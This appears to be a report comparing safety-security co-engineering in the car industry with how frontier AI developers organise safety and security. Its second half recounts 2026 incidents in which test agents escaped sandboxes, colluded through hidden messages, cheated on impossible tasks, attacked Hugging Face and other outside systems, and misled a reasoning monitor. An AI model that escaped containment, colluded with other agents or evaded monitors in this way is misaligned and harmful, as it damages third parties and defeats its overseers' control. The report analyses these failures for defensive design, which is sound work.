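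Manufacturers and suppliers find it harder to settle everything in advance when software learns from data. In the interviews for *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), engineers said that contract requirements for this software are often too abstract to guide the work. The companies discover together, during development, the conditions in which the software has to operate. Suppliers have traditionally shown customers their work only in joint reviews, but one interviewee reported that a manufacturer would pay extra for a joint team.

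## What interviews, surveys and reviews show about practice

The Chalmers researchers asked a manufacturer and a supplier how they communicate about product requirements in general. Other researchers have asked engineers specifically about safety and security. Most of these studies are small, and some cover only security, but they tell us more about everyday work than the standards, which describe what companies should do.

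### Surveys from 2017 to 2019

Huber, Brunner and colleagues (2018), in *Roadblocks on the Highway to Secure Cars*, studied how European car companies combine safety and security during development and reported "significant deficits". According to Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2019), in *System Safety Practice*, Huber's team interviewed eight practitioners and found companies particularly weak at tracing how a security change affects safety.

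Johnson and Kelly later proposed linking safety and security arguments so that such effects can be traced. Huber and colleagues conducted eight interviews, which is enough to show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

From July to September 2017, Gleirscher and Nyokabi ran an online questionnaire for safety practitioners. They advertised it in LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and similar places. They received 124 responses, 93 of them complete. Aerospace and cars were the most common fields.

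Ninety-five people rated ten statements about safety and security. Most agreed that safety depends on security, that safety and security engineers rarely interact when they write requirements or assess the finished system, and that a lack of collaboration is hazardous and inefficient. Agreement with eight of the statements ranged from 65 to 91 per cent. Only about a third of respondents agreed with the other two, which described security as depending on safety.

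The answers about how often the two groups meet are more reliable than those about the consequences. A safety engineer knows whether anyone from security came to the requirements meetings, but can only guess how many hazards the team missed because nobody came. Some respondents also complained that the questions were leading. Only three respondents identified themselves as IT security practitioners, so the results describe the relationship almost entirely from the safety side.

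SAE and Synopsys, a company that sold security testing software, commissioned a much larger survey. For Ponemon Institute's *Securing the Modern Vehicle* (2019), 593 people who work on or assess the security of car components answered questions in July and August 2018. That was 3.7 per cent of the 15,900 people in the sampling frame, and those with strong opinions about security were probably more likely to reply. One question concerned where the company's product security engineers work:

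| Place in the company | Manufacturers | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| IT security team | 25% | 16% |
| Individual product development teams | 21% | 25% |
| Functional safety team | 21% | 13% |
| Central product security team | 15% | 6% |
| No established programme or team | 18% | 41% |

These figures predate UN Regulation 155, so the 18 per cent for manufacturers has probably fallen sharply. The regulation does not require suppliers to hold their own certificate, so their figure may have fallen less.

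Many companies also looked for vulnerabilities late. Only 19 per cent of respondents said their company looked for them during requirements and design, and 28 per cent during development and testing. The Ponemon Institute adds these figures and reports that 47 per cent of companies check in one of the two phases. But respondents could choose several phases, so the correct figure could be anywhere from 28 to 47 per cent.

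Partners in the SECREDAS research project, a consortium of 69 organisations, answered a questionnaire between November 2018 and February 2019. Shan, Schoitsch and colleagues analysed the 21 responses in *A Survey on the Application of Safety, Security, and Privacy Standards*. For each standard, respondents said whether they used it in their daily work, why they used it, and who checked that they complied.

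Among security standards, respondents most often used the ISO/IEC 27000 series, which covers how an organisation manages information security, and the Common Criteria. Customers and regulators demanded safety standards much more often than security standards. For safety analysis, respondents commonly used FMEA, fault trees and the HARA. For security analysis, they most often used STRIDE and the Common Criteria, but their choices varied more. Shan and colleagues did not list SAHARA, FMVEA or any other combined method among those in common use.

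One survey concluded that companies had not widely adopted a joint view of safety and security, but that its 21 responses were too few to explain why. One likely reason is that ISO/SAE 21434 was still a draft at the time and J3061 was voluntary.

### Studies from 2024 to 2026

*Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) is about the structured arguments that engineers write to show that a product is acceptably secure. After a smaller study with technical leaders who knew both fields, the researchers held a workshop and interviews at one company. The workshop groups had 45 minutes to describe who would use such arguments and what for. For example, a project manager might use one to decide whether a product is ready for release.

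A security expert from the company attended the interviews to help the discussion along. The expert's presence may have discouraged people from calling the arguments a waste of time. A workshop like this is also more useful for finding possible uses than for predicting whether busy engineers would keep the arguments up to date.

The evidence behind such arguments includes test results, design reviews and certificates. Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues studied how companies handle it in *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (2024), holding seven two-hour interview sessions at six European companies, four in the car industry and two in medical technology. The companies failed to recognise relevant documents as security evidence and had no adequate way of managing it across the organisation. Mohamad and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in education and partly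 to a lack of processes.

This weakness reduces the savings that Skoglund and colleagues found in testing. For example, a security assessor can reuse a safety team's test showing that a brake controller keeps working under a flood of messages, but only if the assessor knows about the test and can find the report.

Mohamad and colleagues chose the six companies in their study from among their own contacts. Other companies often told the researchers that they planned to work on security evidence but had not yet started. The six were therefore probably ahead of most, which makes their shortcomings more worrying.

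Wagner (2025), in *Cross-Divisional Cybersecurity Risk Management in Automotive*, interviewed cybersecurity professionals at six car manufacturers for the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC. The interviews examined how vehicle engineering, production and backend services, which run the servers that cars connect to, coordinate their security work. *Mastering Cross-Divisional Cybersecurity Risk Management in the Automotive Industry*, also by Wagner, reports that only four of the manufacturers had any strategy for this coordination, and that they often applied it inconsistently. Some divisions used spreadsheets and others specialised software, and their risk scales were rarely compatible.

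For wireless updates, for example, production staff load cryptographic keys into the control units, backend staff protect the key that signs each update, and vehicle engineers program the car to check the signature. A mistake by any of them could let an attacker install false software. The vehicle engineers know how such software could hurt people, but Wagner's interviewees said that divisions rarely share these damage scenarios. The backend staff might then rate theft of the signing key as a financial risk and choose protections on that basis.

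All the interviewees rated the potential benefit of coordination as high or very high, but they also worried about bureaucracy and leaks of sensitive information. They were security specialists judging a proposal to improve security, so their enthusiasm is not surprising. Fraunhofer AISEC also develops such methods with manufacturers. Safety engineers might have worried more about the extra work.

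Two other studies from 2025 included people from the car industry but dealt with security alone. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* reports 22 security researchers' assumptions about industrial practice and later interviews with practitioners about how they engineer security features. *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* is based on interviews with 20 developers, architects and project managers in the German software industry about current and future problems. Neither study was designed to examine how these people work with safety engineers.

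The most recent user study, *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026), concerns SAFT-GT, a set of programs that adds attacks to a fault tree. The example tree shows how a drone might crash into a person because of a damaged rotor, a miscalculated path or lost messages. Safety experts draw the tree by hand, and the programs then use public databases of software vulnerabilities to add attacks, such as flooding the drone's receiver until it loses genuine messages.

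Pekaric and colleagues presented SAFT-GT to experts at a two-hour workshop with discussions and two surveys. The experts considered the tool relevant and practical, but they were judging it from the developers' presentation, not from months of use on their own products. They also knew more about safety than security, so they were better qualified to assess the fault trees than the attacks added to them.

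SAFT-GT's estimates of attack likelihood need closer checking. They use a public score for the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability within 12 months of its disclosure. The score covers attacks anywhere in the world, not attacks on one particular drone. The programs then combine it with failure probabilities in a single calculation. Nigam and colleagues had criticised this kind of mixture.

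At least one manufacturer has looked for a similar tool. Fraunhofer IEM's *Analysis of the interaction between security and safety measures* describes how the institute interviewed BMW experts and then built a prototype that calculates critical combinations of errors and attacks. The institute does not report how many people it interviewed or whether BMW's engineers use the prototype in ordinary projects.

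Regulation has since become a larger concern. The SECREDAS partners had felt regulatory pressure mainly over safety. In the *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026) from Perforce, which sells development tools, the most common answer on software security was the difficulty of meeting rules on cybersecurity approval, at 38 per cent.

### Reviews of the published methods

Researchers have done more to invent combined methods than to test them. Kavallieratos and co-workers reviewed 68 such methods, but direct comparisons are much rarer. The four comparisons described in earlier sections cover only CHASSIS, FMVEA, STPA-Sec and STPA-DFSec, and people who had helped to invent one of the methods carried out two of them.

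Counting the methods that anyone has tried on a real system is harder. Chockalingam and colleagues reviewed only methods that had been applied to at least one real case or example involving a control system. A method could therefore qualify through an invented example, such as a fictional chemical reactor, without involving a company. The review also excluded methods that nobody had applied, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of published methods have never been applied.

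The combined field is still small. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) counted publications that mention safety, security or both, and found that the number mentioning both had grown but remained much lower than the number for either field alone. A literature review by Lisova and co-workers, cited by Mohamad and colleagues, found that the combined work concentrates on safety and on security problems that affect it.

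The reviews and the SECREDAS answers suggest that engineers have good reason to stay with methods they know. An engineer who has used FMEA for ten years can see its faults, but has little evidence that any particular one of the 68 alternatives would work better at their company.

### Separate teams and scarce skills

The clearest finding across the studies is that safety and security engineers have too little contact early in a project. Gleirscher and Nyokabi's respondents reported this directly, and the late vulnerability checks reported in the Ponemon Institute's survey suggest the same. If nobody looks for vulnerabilities until after the design phase, safety engineers have no security results to discuss while the design is still easy to change.

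Few people know both safety and security. Only four of Gleirscher and Nyokabi's respondents said they were familiar with methods for analysing security threats, and 62 per cent of the Ponemon Institute's respondents said their organisation lacked the security skills it needed. Wagner's interviewees recommended specialists who could explain the needs of one division to another. Such specialists could do the same for safety and security teams, but a company already short of security engineers will struggle to spare one.

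Training safety engineers to think like attackers may be more realistic. In Gleirscher and Nyokabi's survey, 61 per cent agreed that adversarial thinking improves hazard analysis, and only 5 per cent disagreed. After a few days of such training, a safety engineer might notice that an intruder at a charging station can both falsify the temperature and switch off the heat alarm, though the engineer still could not carry out a penetration test.

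Differences in vocabulary are well documented, but some of the evidence comes from within security. Wagner found that people who all worked on cybersecurity used different terms. Vehicle engineers might talk about attack paths, IT staff about risk scenarios and production staff about threat vectors. A company that writes a dictionary for its safety and security teams may therefore have to agree on the security terms first.

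The surveys differ on whether companies provide enough resources. Gleirscher and Nyokabi concluded that a lack of resources only occasionally limits safety work, although 36 per cent of their respondents said that economic factors often strongly influence how companies handle hazards. In Ponemon Institute's survey, 51 per cent of respondents said their organisation did not give cybersecurity enough money and staff. Both results may be right, because the surveys asked different people different questions. Safety departments in these industries are also older than security departments and have had decades to secure a budget.

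If security teams are smaller than safety teams, a rule that requires both to attend every joint meeting takes up a larger share of the security team's staff. A safety department of 40 people can easily send two to a meeting, but the average product security team in Ponemon Institute's survey had nine full-time employees, so two people would be more than a fifth of the team. This supports Johnson and Kelly's case for exchanging specified information at agreed points instead.

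### Security engineers in the safety department

About one in six respondents to Ponemon Institute's survey said that product security belonged to the functional safety team. Security engineers on that team can easily talk to safety engineers, but a safety manager has good reason to prioritize threats that could injure someone. Theft, fraud and loss of privacy could then receive too little attention, even though SAE had named such threats as a reason for a separate security process.

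The Ponemon Institute did not test whether this happens. It counted the arrangements but did not compare how many vulnerabilities each kind of team found or how quickly it repaired them. Even with those figures, the teams would be hard to compare, because companies that place security in the safety team may differ from others in size, products and experience.

Research on combined methods provides some indirect support for the concern. Lisova and co-workers found that it concentrates on safety. One example is SAFT-GT, in which Pekaric and colleagues consider confidentiality only where a breach could make the system fail. That limit is reasonable for a tool meant to prevent crashes, but a security department that used only this tool would miss a drone secretly sending its pictures to a stranger.

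It is sensible for a small supplier to place its first security engineer among its safety engineers, provided that this person can also report theft and privacy problems to someone outside the safety department. The safety engineers already know the product and are used to systematic analysis. The realistic alternative may be to have no security team, as was the case at 41 per cent of suppliers in 2018.

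### Whether co-engineering improves outcomes

None of the studies described here measures whether co-engineering leads to fewer accidents, fewer successful attacks or fewer defects. Gleirscher and Nyokabi's respondents and Wagner's interviewees believed that collaboration helps, but neither study compared products developed with and without it. AQUAS claimed that its interaction points reveal conflicts earlier, but its final summary gave no figures.

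The evidence for safety engineering alone is not much better. Gleirscher and Nyokabi searched for published studies of whether current methods make software and control systems contribute less to hazards, and found none. They also cite McDermid and Rae, who asked how systems had become so safe "despite inadequate and inadequately applied techniques". The lack of proof is therefore common to safety engineering and co-engineering, but it is still a reason to be cautious about expensive versions of co-engineering.

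Accident statistics are unlikely to show whether these methods work. In earlier work, Gleirscher and a co-author examined more than 370 reports of accidents and incidents from 2000 to 2016, mainly in aviation, road transport and rail. They found no IT security problem listed as a root cause. Investigators may have missed such problems, since the reports often contained little about less obvious causes. But if the recorded number is zero, better engineering cannot reduce it, and a company with no such accidents may have good methods or may not have been attacked.

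Late design conflicts would be easier to count because they are more common. In Ponemon Institute's survey, 59 per cent of respondents knew of cases where insecure technology had led to unintended interactions between components during integration testing, and 67 per cent knew of delayed or missed release dates. A company could record how many conflicts between safety and security requirements its engineers find after the design is fixed, and how many working days each one takes up.

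Such a study would still need many projects. Suppose 40 per cent of projects normally have a serious late conflict and co-engineering halves this to 20 per cent. Researchers would need about 80 projects with co-engineering and 80 without to meet the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect). If the normal rate were 10 per cent and co-engineering still halved it, they would need more than 400 of each. Few companies have that many comparable projects, so several would have to pool their records, including records of mistakes they would not want competitors to see.

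## How frontier AI developers organise safety and security

Companies that train frontier AI models also divide safety and security between departments, but they split the work differently from car makers. Their safety teams study what a model does. They test whether it causes harm of its own accord (a problem of alignment) and whether people can misuse it, for instance to plan a biological attack. Their security teams protect the company's code, computers and model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could copy them.

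Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the work more finely. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has separate goals for alignment, for safeguards against dangerous use, and for security against theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. AI companies usually treat deliberate misuse as a safety problem, whereas a car maker would assign the handling of deliberate misuse to its security engineers.

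When a model breaks into someone else's computer during a test, it is not obvious whether the safety or the security department should handle it. The model acts like an intruder, but it is also the company's own product, and the fault may lie in its training. OpenAI and Anthropic both dealt with such cases in 2026.

### Arrangements in use

Anthropic has a separate security function. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a security team that directs the defence of the company's systems, while other teams handle alignment training and check the environments in which models learn. OpenAI's safety teams have been part of research since July 2026.

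OpenAI also has two committees for decisions about risk, according to its technical report of 26 August 2026. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from several departments, judges whether safeguards are adequate, oversees the company's Preparedness Framework for dangerous capabilities, and makes recommendations to management. Above it, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees both subjects.

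Companies also lend staff between departments and let outside testers work on their premises. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) mentions a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The pilot studied the risk from AI agents inside these companies, so it gives little information about how Google and Meta divide work between departments.

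### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who moved from head of alignment to the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader once before in the previous two years.

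Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Chen also wrote in a memo to staff, which WIRED saw, that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. The attack on Hugging Face cannot have prompted the reorganisation, because the attack began a day after WIRED's report and OpenAI did not discover its own part in it until 20 July.

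A dispute about a different team followed in August. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI called this streamlining before its stock market flotation. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the story and added the company's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) shows that OpenAI gave the same statement to another outlet. By 18 August the Financial Times had not withdrawn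 its report.

The two accounts describe nearly the same arrangement and differ mainly on whether several specialists under one head still count as a team. Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. If OpenAI's statement is accurate, Jain does, but she is also responsible for the rest of the safety work. A combined assessment matters most when dangers interact. For example, a model's hacking skill and its ability to improve other models may together pose a greater risk than either specialist would report alone.

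OpenAI also lost people who knew the earlier arrangements. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of Heidecke, the head of ethics, the chief futurist and a former leader of safety teams. The chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, had run the Mission Alignment team until OpenAI dissolved it. Gizmodo describes that team as the apparent successor to another dissolved group, the Superalignment Team.

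### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, which use software tools for long periods without a person directing each step. To measure their full capabilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and relied on isolation instead. Each agent had a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer without direct internet access, but could still reach an internal store of software packages. The agents found flaws in that store and got out through it.

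There had been signs of trouble for weeks. The dates below come from the technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet | An internal team sees an agent doing this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to a security test and learn of the messages; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
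| 4–5 July | Agent activity brings down the package store | Responders find that agents had gained administrator rights; OpenAI starts repairs |
| 7 July | Security tests resume | The leaders of the incident response do not know how the agents have been communicating |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| 17 July | Hugging Face has announced a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
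| 19–20 July | Another alert | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and stops the tests |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a member of the research organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined to help the group cheat on the test.

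Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The 27 June alert was one it failed to act on. The responders understood what the agents were doing, but the leaders handling the outage eight days later did not have this information. A security engineer might reasonably see odd traffic inside a hacking test as part of the test. An alignment researcher would be more likely to worry about agents cooperating without permission, but might not know which computers the agents could reach.

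OpenAI later wrote that such behaviour does not always "fit neatly" into its usual categories of safety and security incidents. It concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The people who choose and maintain the tests also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. Some of these were impossible, and agents with no honest way to finish them kept looking for other ways.

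The technical report describes a new protocol that will specify which teams must respond to misbehaving models, who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. OpenAI has also extended the automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, and alerts now go to researchers and security engineers together. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when responders needed a reason to stop the test.

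OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate when it already knew what to look for. Later in the year, an employee from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses.

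The pauses disrupted OpenAI's model development. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the incident, along with models derived from it. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that work on OpenAI's next model, Astra, also had to wait until the company had moved it to better-protected systems. On 26 August, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

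### Anthropic's incidents and the engineers it moved

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic added a fourth, from January 2026, in a later assessment. The same outside company had built all the tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it.

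The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught these incidents. The letter put the longest delay at about three months, but the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, until Anthropic found it in August.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later changed its mind. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, and the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now regrets making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. The diagnosis affects who fixes the problem. Whoever configures the tests handles operational failures and whoever trains the model handles alignment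 failures, and in this case both had work to do.

Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It also stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. When the outside tests resumed, it asked the testers to follow rules that resemble the car industry's interface agreements. Testers should check that the test environment is isolated before every test, confirm that the task has a solution, tell the model what it may access, and monitor each run so that they can stop it.

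Anthropic made some of its largest changes before this. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

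Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month because the number of environments was growing faster than staff could check them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, including tasks that rewarded cheating.

Despite all this, Anthropic admits that the security effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The gap was at a boundary between organisations, as were most of the flaws in the car hacked in 2011. Moving 150 engineers shows that a company can shift its priorities quickly, but someone also has to identify the work that nobody is overseeing.

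### Merging and independence

OpenAI merged safety with research in July. The Hugging Face attack exposed a different gap, between the people who had seen how the agents behaved and those leading the incident response. Someone can therefore support closer work between safety and security without wanting safety to report to a research leader.

Anthropic's experiments provide some of the best arguments for close contact between safety and security teams. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the same model without that training and several released models behaved less badly. If faults in training can produce a model that attacks other systems, the security team needs to know what the training teams are doing. Anthropic also tested a new monitor on the record of the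 Mythos 5 incident. The monitor missed the attack because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Security engineers who rely on such a monitor need colleagues who understand how models can mislead it.

Chen similarly argues for placing safety inside research because safety staff can do more about a model while it is still in training. But a vice president responsible for both has to weigh a safety delay against her own department's schedule. The faster training and shorter release cycles that Chen mentioned make this conflict more likely. ISO 26262 requires an assessor from outside the department for its most demanding grade. OpenAI's nearest internal equivalent is the Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations, so much depends on how closely the board's committee follows the work.

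These arguments are compatible because they concern different tasks. Safety and security staff should share alerts and investigate together, but the power to stop a run is safer with someone whose success does not depend on finishing it. OpenAI's joint alerts leave the two departments separate, much like J3061's option of parallel processes with planned communication. On 26 August, OpenAI was still working out who would have the power to stop and restart a run.

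### What outsiders cannot see

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies that caused them. METR's investigation at OpenAI is the main exception, but its terms were narrow. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. METR therefore did not examine who knew what in May, the central question about the organisation.

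OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's report. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. It also disclosed that it worried other companies might not invite investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

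According to The Decoder, METR has called for fuller investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the planned remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to this kind of investigation. It initially runs for eight weeks, includes records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

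Reporting lines are even harder to check. The public learned of OpenAI's July reorganisation from a memo that Wired saw, and of the change to its preparedness work from a newspaper report that the company disputes. An organisation chart would show who reports to whom, but not whether a security engineer who receives an alert at night knows which alignment researcher to call.

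## Which methods transfer to building and testing frontier AI

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two fields by intent, as earlier writers on safety and security did. AI safety deals with unintended harm, including harm from a model with the wrong objectives, and AI security deals with deliberate attacks on an AI system. By this definition, the attack on Hugging Face was a safety failure at OpenAI, since no person intended it. But Hugging Face still had to treat it as a break-in, and the agents had searched for weaknesses much as a human intruder would.

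The definitions are therefore more useful for planning research than for deciding who answers an alert. Lin and colleagues describe how each kind of failure can lead to the other. Tallam (2025), who works partly for a security company, argues in *Security-First AI* that developers should put security first, because an attacker can manipulate even a well-aligned model if its data and computers are unprotected. That is true, but security also depends on safety, since Anthropic's experiments with faulty training environments showed that bad training can turn the model into the attacker. Developers need both, so the methods engineers used to combine safety and security in cars and plants are worth testing one by one.

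### Planned meetings and urgent alerts

The case for interaction points is strong. At OpenAI, the people who understood the alert of 27 June had different information from the people who handled the outage a week later. A joint meeting after the first alert could have given both groups the same information.

Car makers can schedule such meetings around design stages that last for months. A model changes throughout its training, and nobody has a detailed design to compare it with, so meetings triggered by events matter more. Scheduled meetings are still useful before a training run, an outside test and each wider release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes similar safety reviews, which were in place by November 2026. A model has to pass one before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. The reviewers consider whether alignment,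 monitoring and isolation are together sufficient, given what the model can do and what it can access.

For urgent cases, OpenAI relies on joint alerts to its safety, security and research staff. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could continue for an hour. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that was online for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. An automatic pause that people can lift afterwards would be safer for the worst alerts, although false alarms would then interrupt more work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the model use it covers.

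### One severity scale, several kinds of likelihood

Car makers can use the same severity scale for hazards and threats while rating the likelihood of faults and attacks separately. An AI developer could do the same. Suppose an agent leaves its test system and an outside company loses its customers' data. The loss is equally severe whatever let the agent out, but the possible causes call for different evidence:

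| Cause | What to rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody leaves a network connection open | How often this happens | Records of configuration mistakes |
| An outsider plants instructions that the agent follows | How difficult the attack is | Security testing |
| The agent looks for a way out by itself | How often it tries, and how capable it is | Capability tests and records of earlier runs |

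The last row has no equivalent in a brake controller, and figures for it are easy to misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. But four of the six came from a single exercise, in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real internet domain. The six runs also involved three different models. Another badly chosen name or a more capable model would change the rate. Until developers have better data, a rating of low, medium or high for each cause fits the evidence better than a calculated probability.

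OpenAI has proposed grading its response to misaligned behaviour by severity. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, objects that an attempt should count as an incident even if something blocked it. Hazard analysis supports this view, because engineers rate a malfunction's severity by the harm it could cause, whether or not it has hurt anyone. A blocked attack on a hospital would then get the same severity rating as a successful one, and the block would lower only the likelihood of harm.

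### The assumption that a test system is isolated

IEC TR 63069 advises engineers to evaluate safety functions as if the security countermeasures worked. A developer that measures a model's hacking skill makes the same assumption about the security of its test system. With its usual safeguards on, the model might refuse the tasks and look less capable than it is, so testers switch them off and rely on isolation, as OpenAI did.

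This requires stronger isolation than a chemical plant needs. A plant's security environment only has to keep intruders away from the shutdown controller. In a hacking test, the agent being tested is the potential intruder, and it starts inside and gets many attempts. If agents escaped in one run in 20,000, the developer should expect about five escapes in 100,000 runs.

Peter Ladkin's main objection to IEC TR 63069 was that it doesn't require anyone to check the security work before safety engineers rely on it. Anthropic's incidents illustrate this problem. According to Help Net Security, neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company running the tests, knew that the test machines were connected to the internet until Anthropic examined its records. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two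 companies.

The assumption therefore needs an owner, a named person who confirms before each test that the system is isolated and can refuse to let the test start. It also needs a check, the simplest of which is to try to reach an outside address from the test machine and confirm that the attempt fails. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SC Media that test networks should block outgoing connections by default and log every attempt. Either measure would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests.

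Neither would have been enough at OpenAI, where agents had no direct connection and got out through the internal package store. Finding that route required examining every service the agents could reach, which OpenAI now recommends. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a plan to use versions of models still in training to attack the sandboxes and the services around them. By November, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models trying to reach the internet or contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

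That is a much harder test than a single connection attempt, but it is partly circular because the developer has to contain the attacking models too. A failed attempt is reassuring only if the model really tried. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some advanced internal models show signs of concealing their reasoning.

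The developer should also consider what happens if the isolation fails, just as the reactor's engineers needed to consider the relief valve. A fictional company that shares its name with a real one is harmless on an isolated network, so test designers who assume the isolation will hold have no reason to look the name up. If they considered a failure, they would choose a name that doesn't lead to a real company. They would also tell the model which systems it may attack, whereas Anthropic's instructions did not limit where it could search.

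OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now monitors all internal use of frontier models with tools. In October 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an inquiry into a similar incident, an unsanctioned attack by Mythos 5 during the institute's own testing.

### An agreement between developer, tester and cloud provider

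An outside test often involves a third company, the cloud provider that rents out the computers. An agreement like those in the car industry would set out who does what, and the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular is a good reason to have one.

However, unlike an ordinary supplier's work, a tester's results are valuable because the tester is independent. The agreement should therefore let the developer insist on containment but not control the findings. The cloud provider is more like a chip maker with hundreds of customers. It probably won't negotiate a special agreement for each test, so the tester has to check that the standard service meets the test's requirements.

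Anthropic now asks testers to check isolation before every test, which is a partial trial of such an agreement. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised stricter checks on its partners' infrastructure and is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good attitude to repairs, but an agreement has to be more specific about who is responsible for what, because the tester controls machines that Anthropic does not.

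### A short STPA-Sec analysis of an outside test

In an invented example, a developer hires a tester to measure a new model's hacking skill on rented cloud computers. STPA-Sec can help the companies work out which entries their agreement needs.

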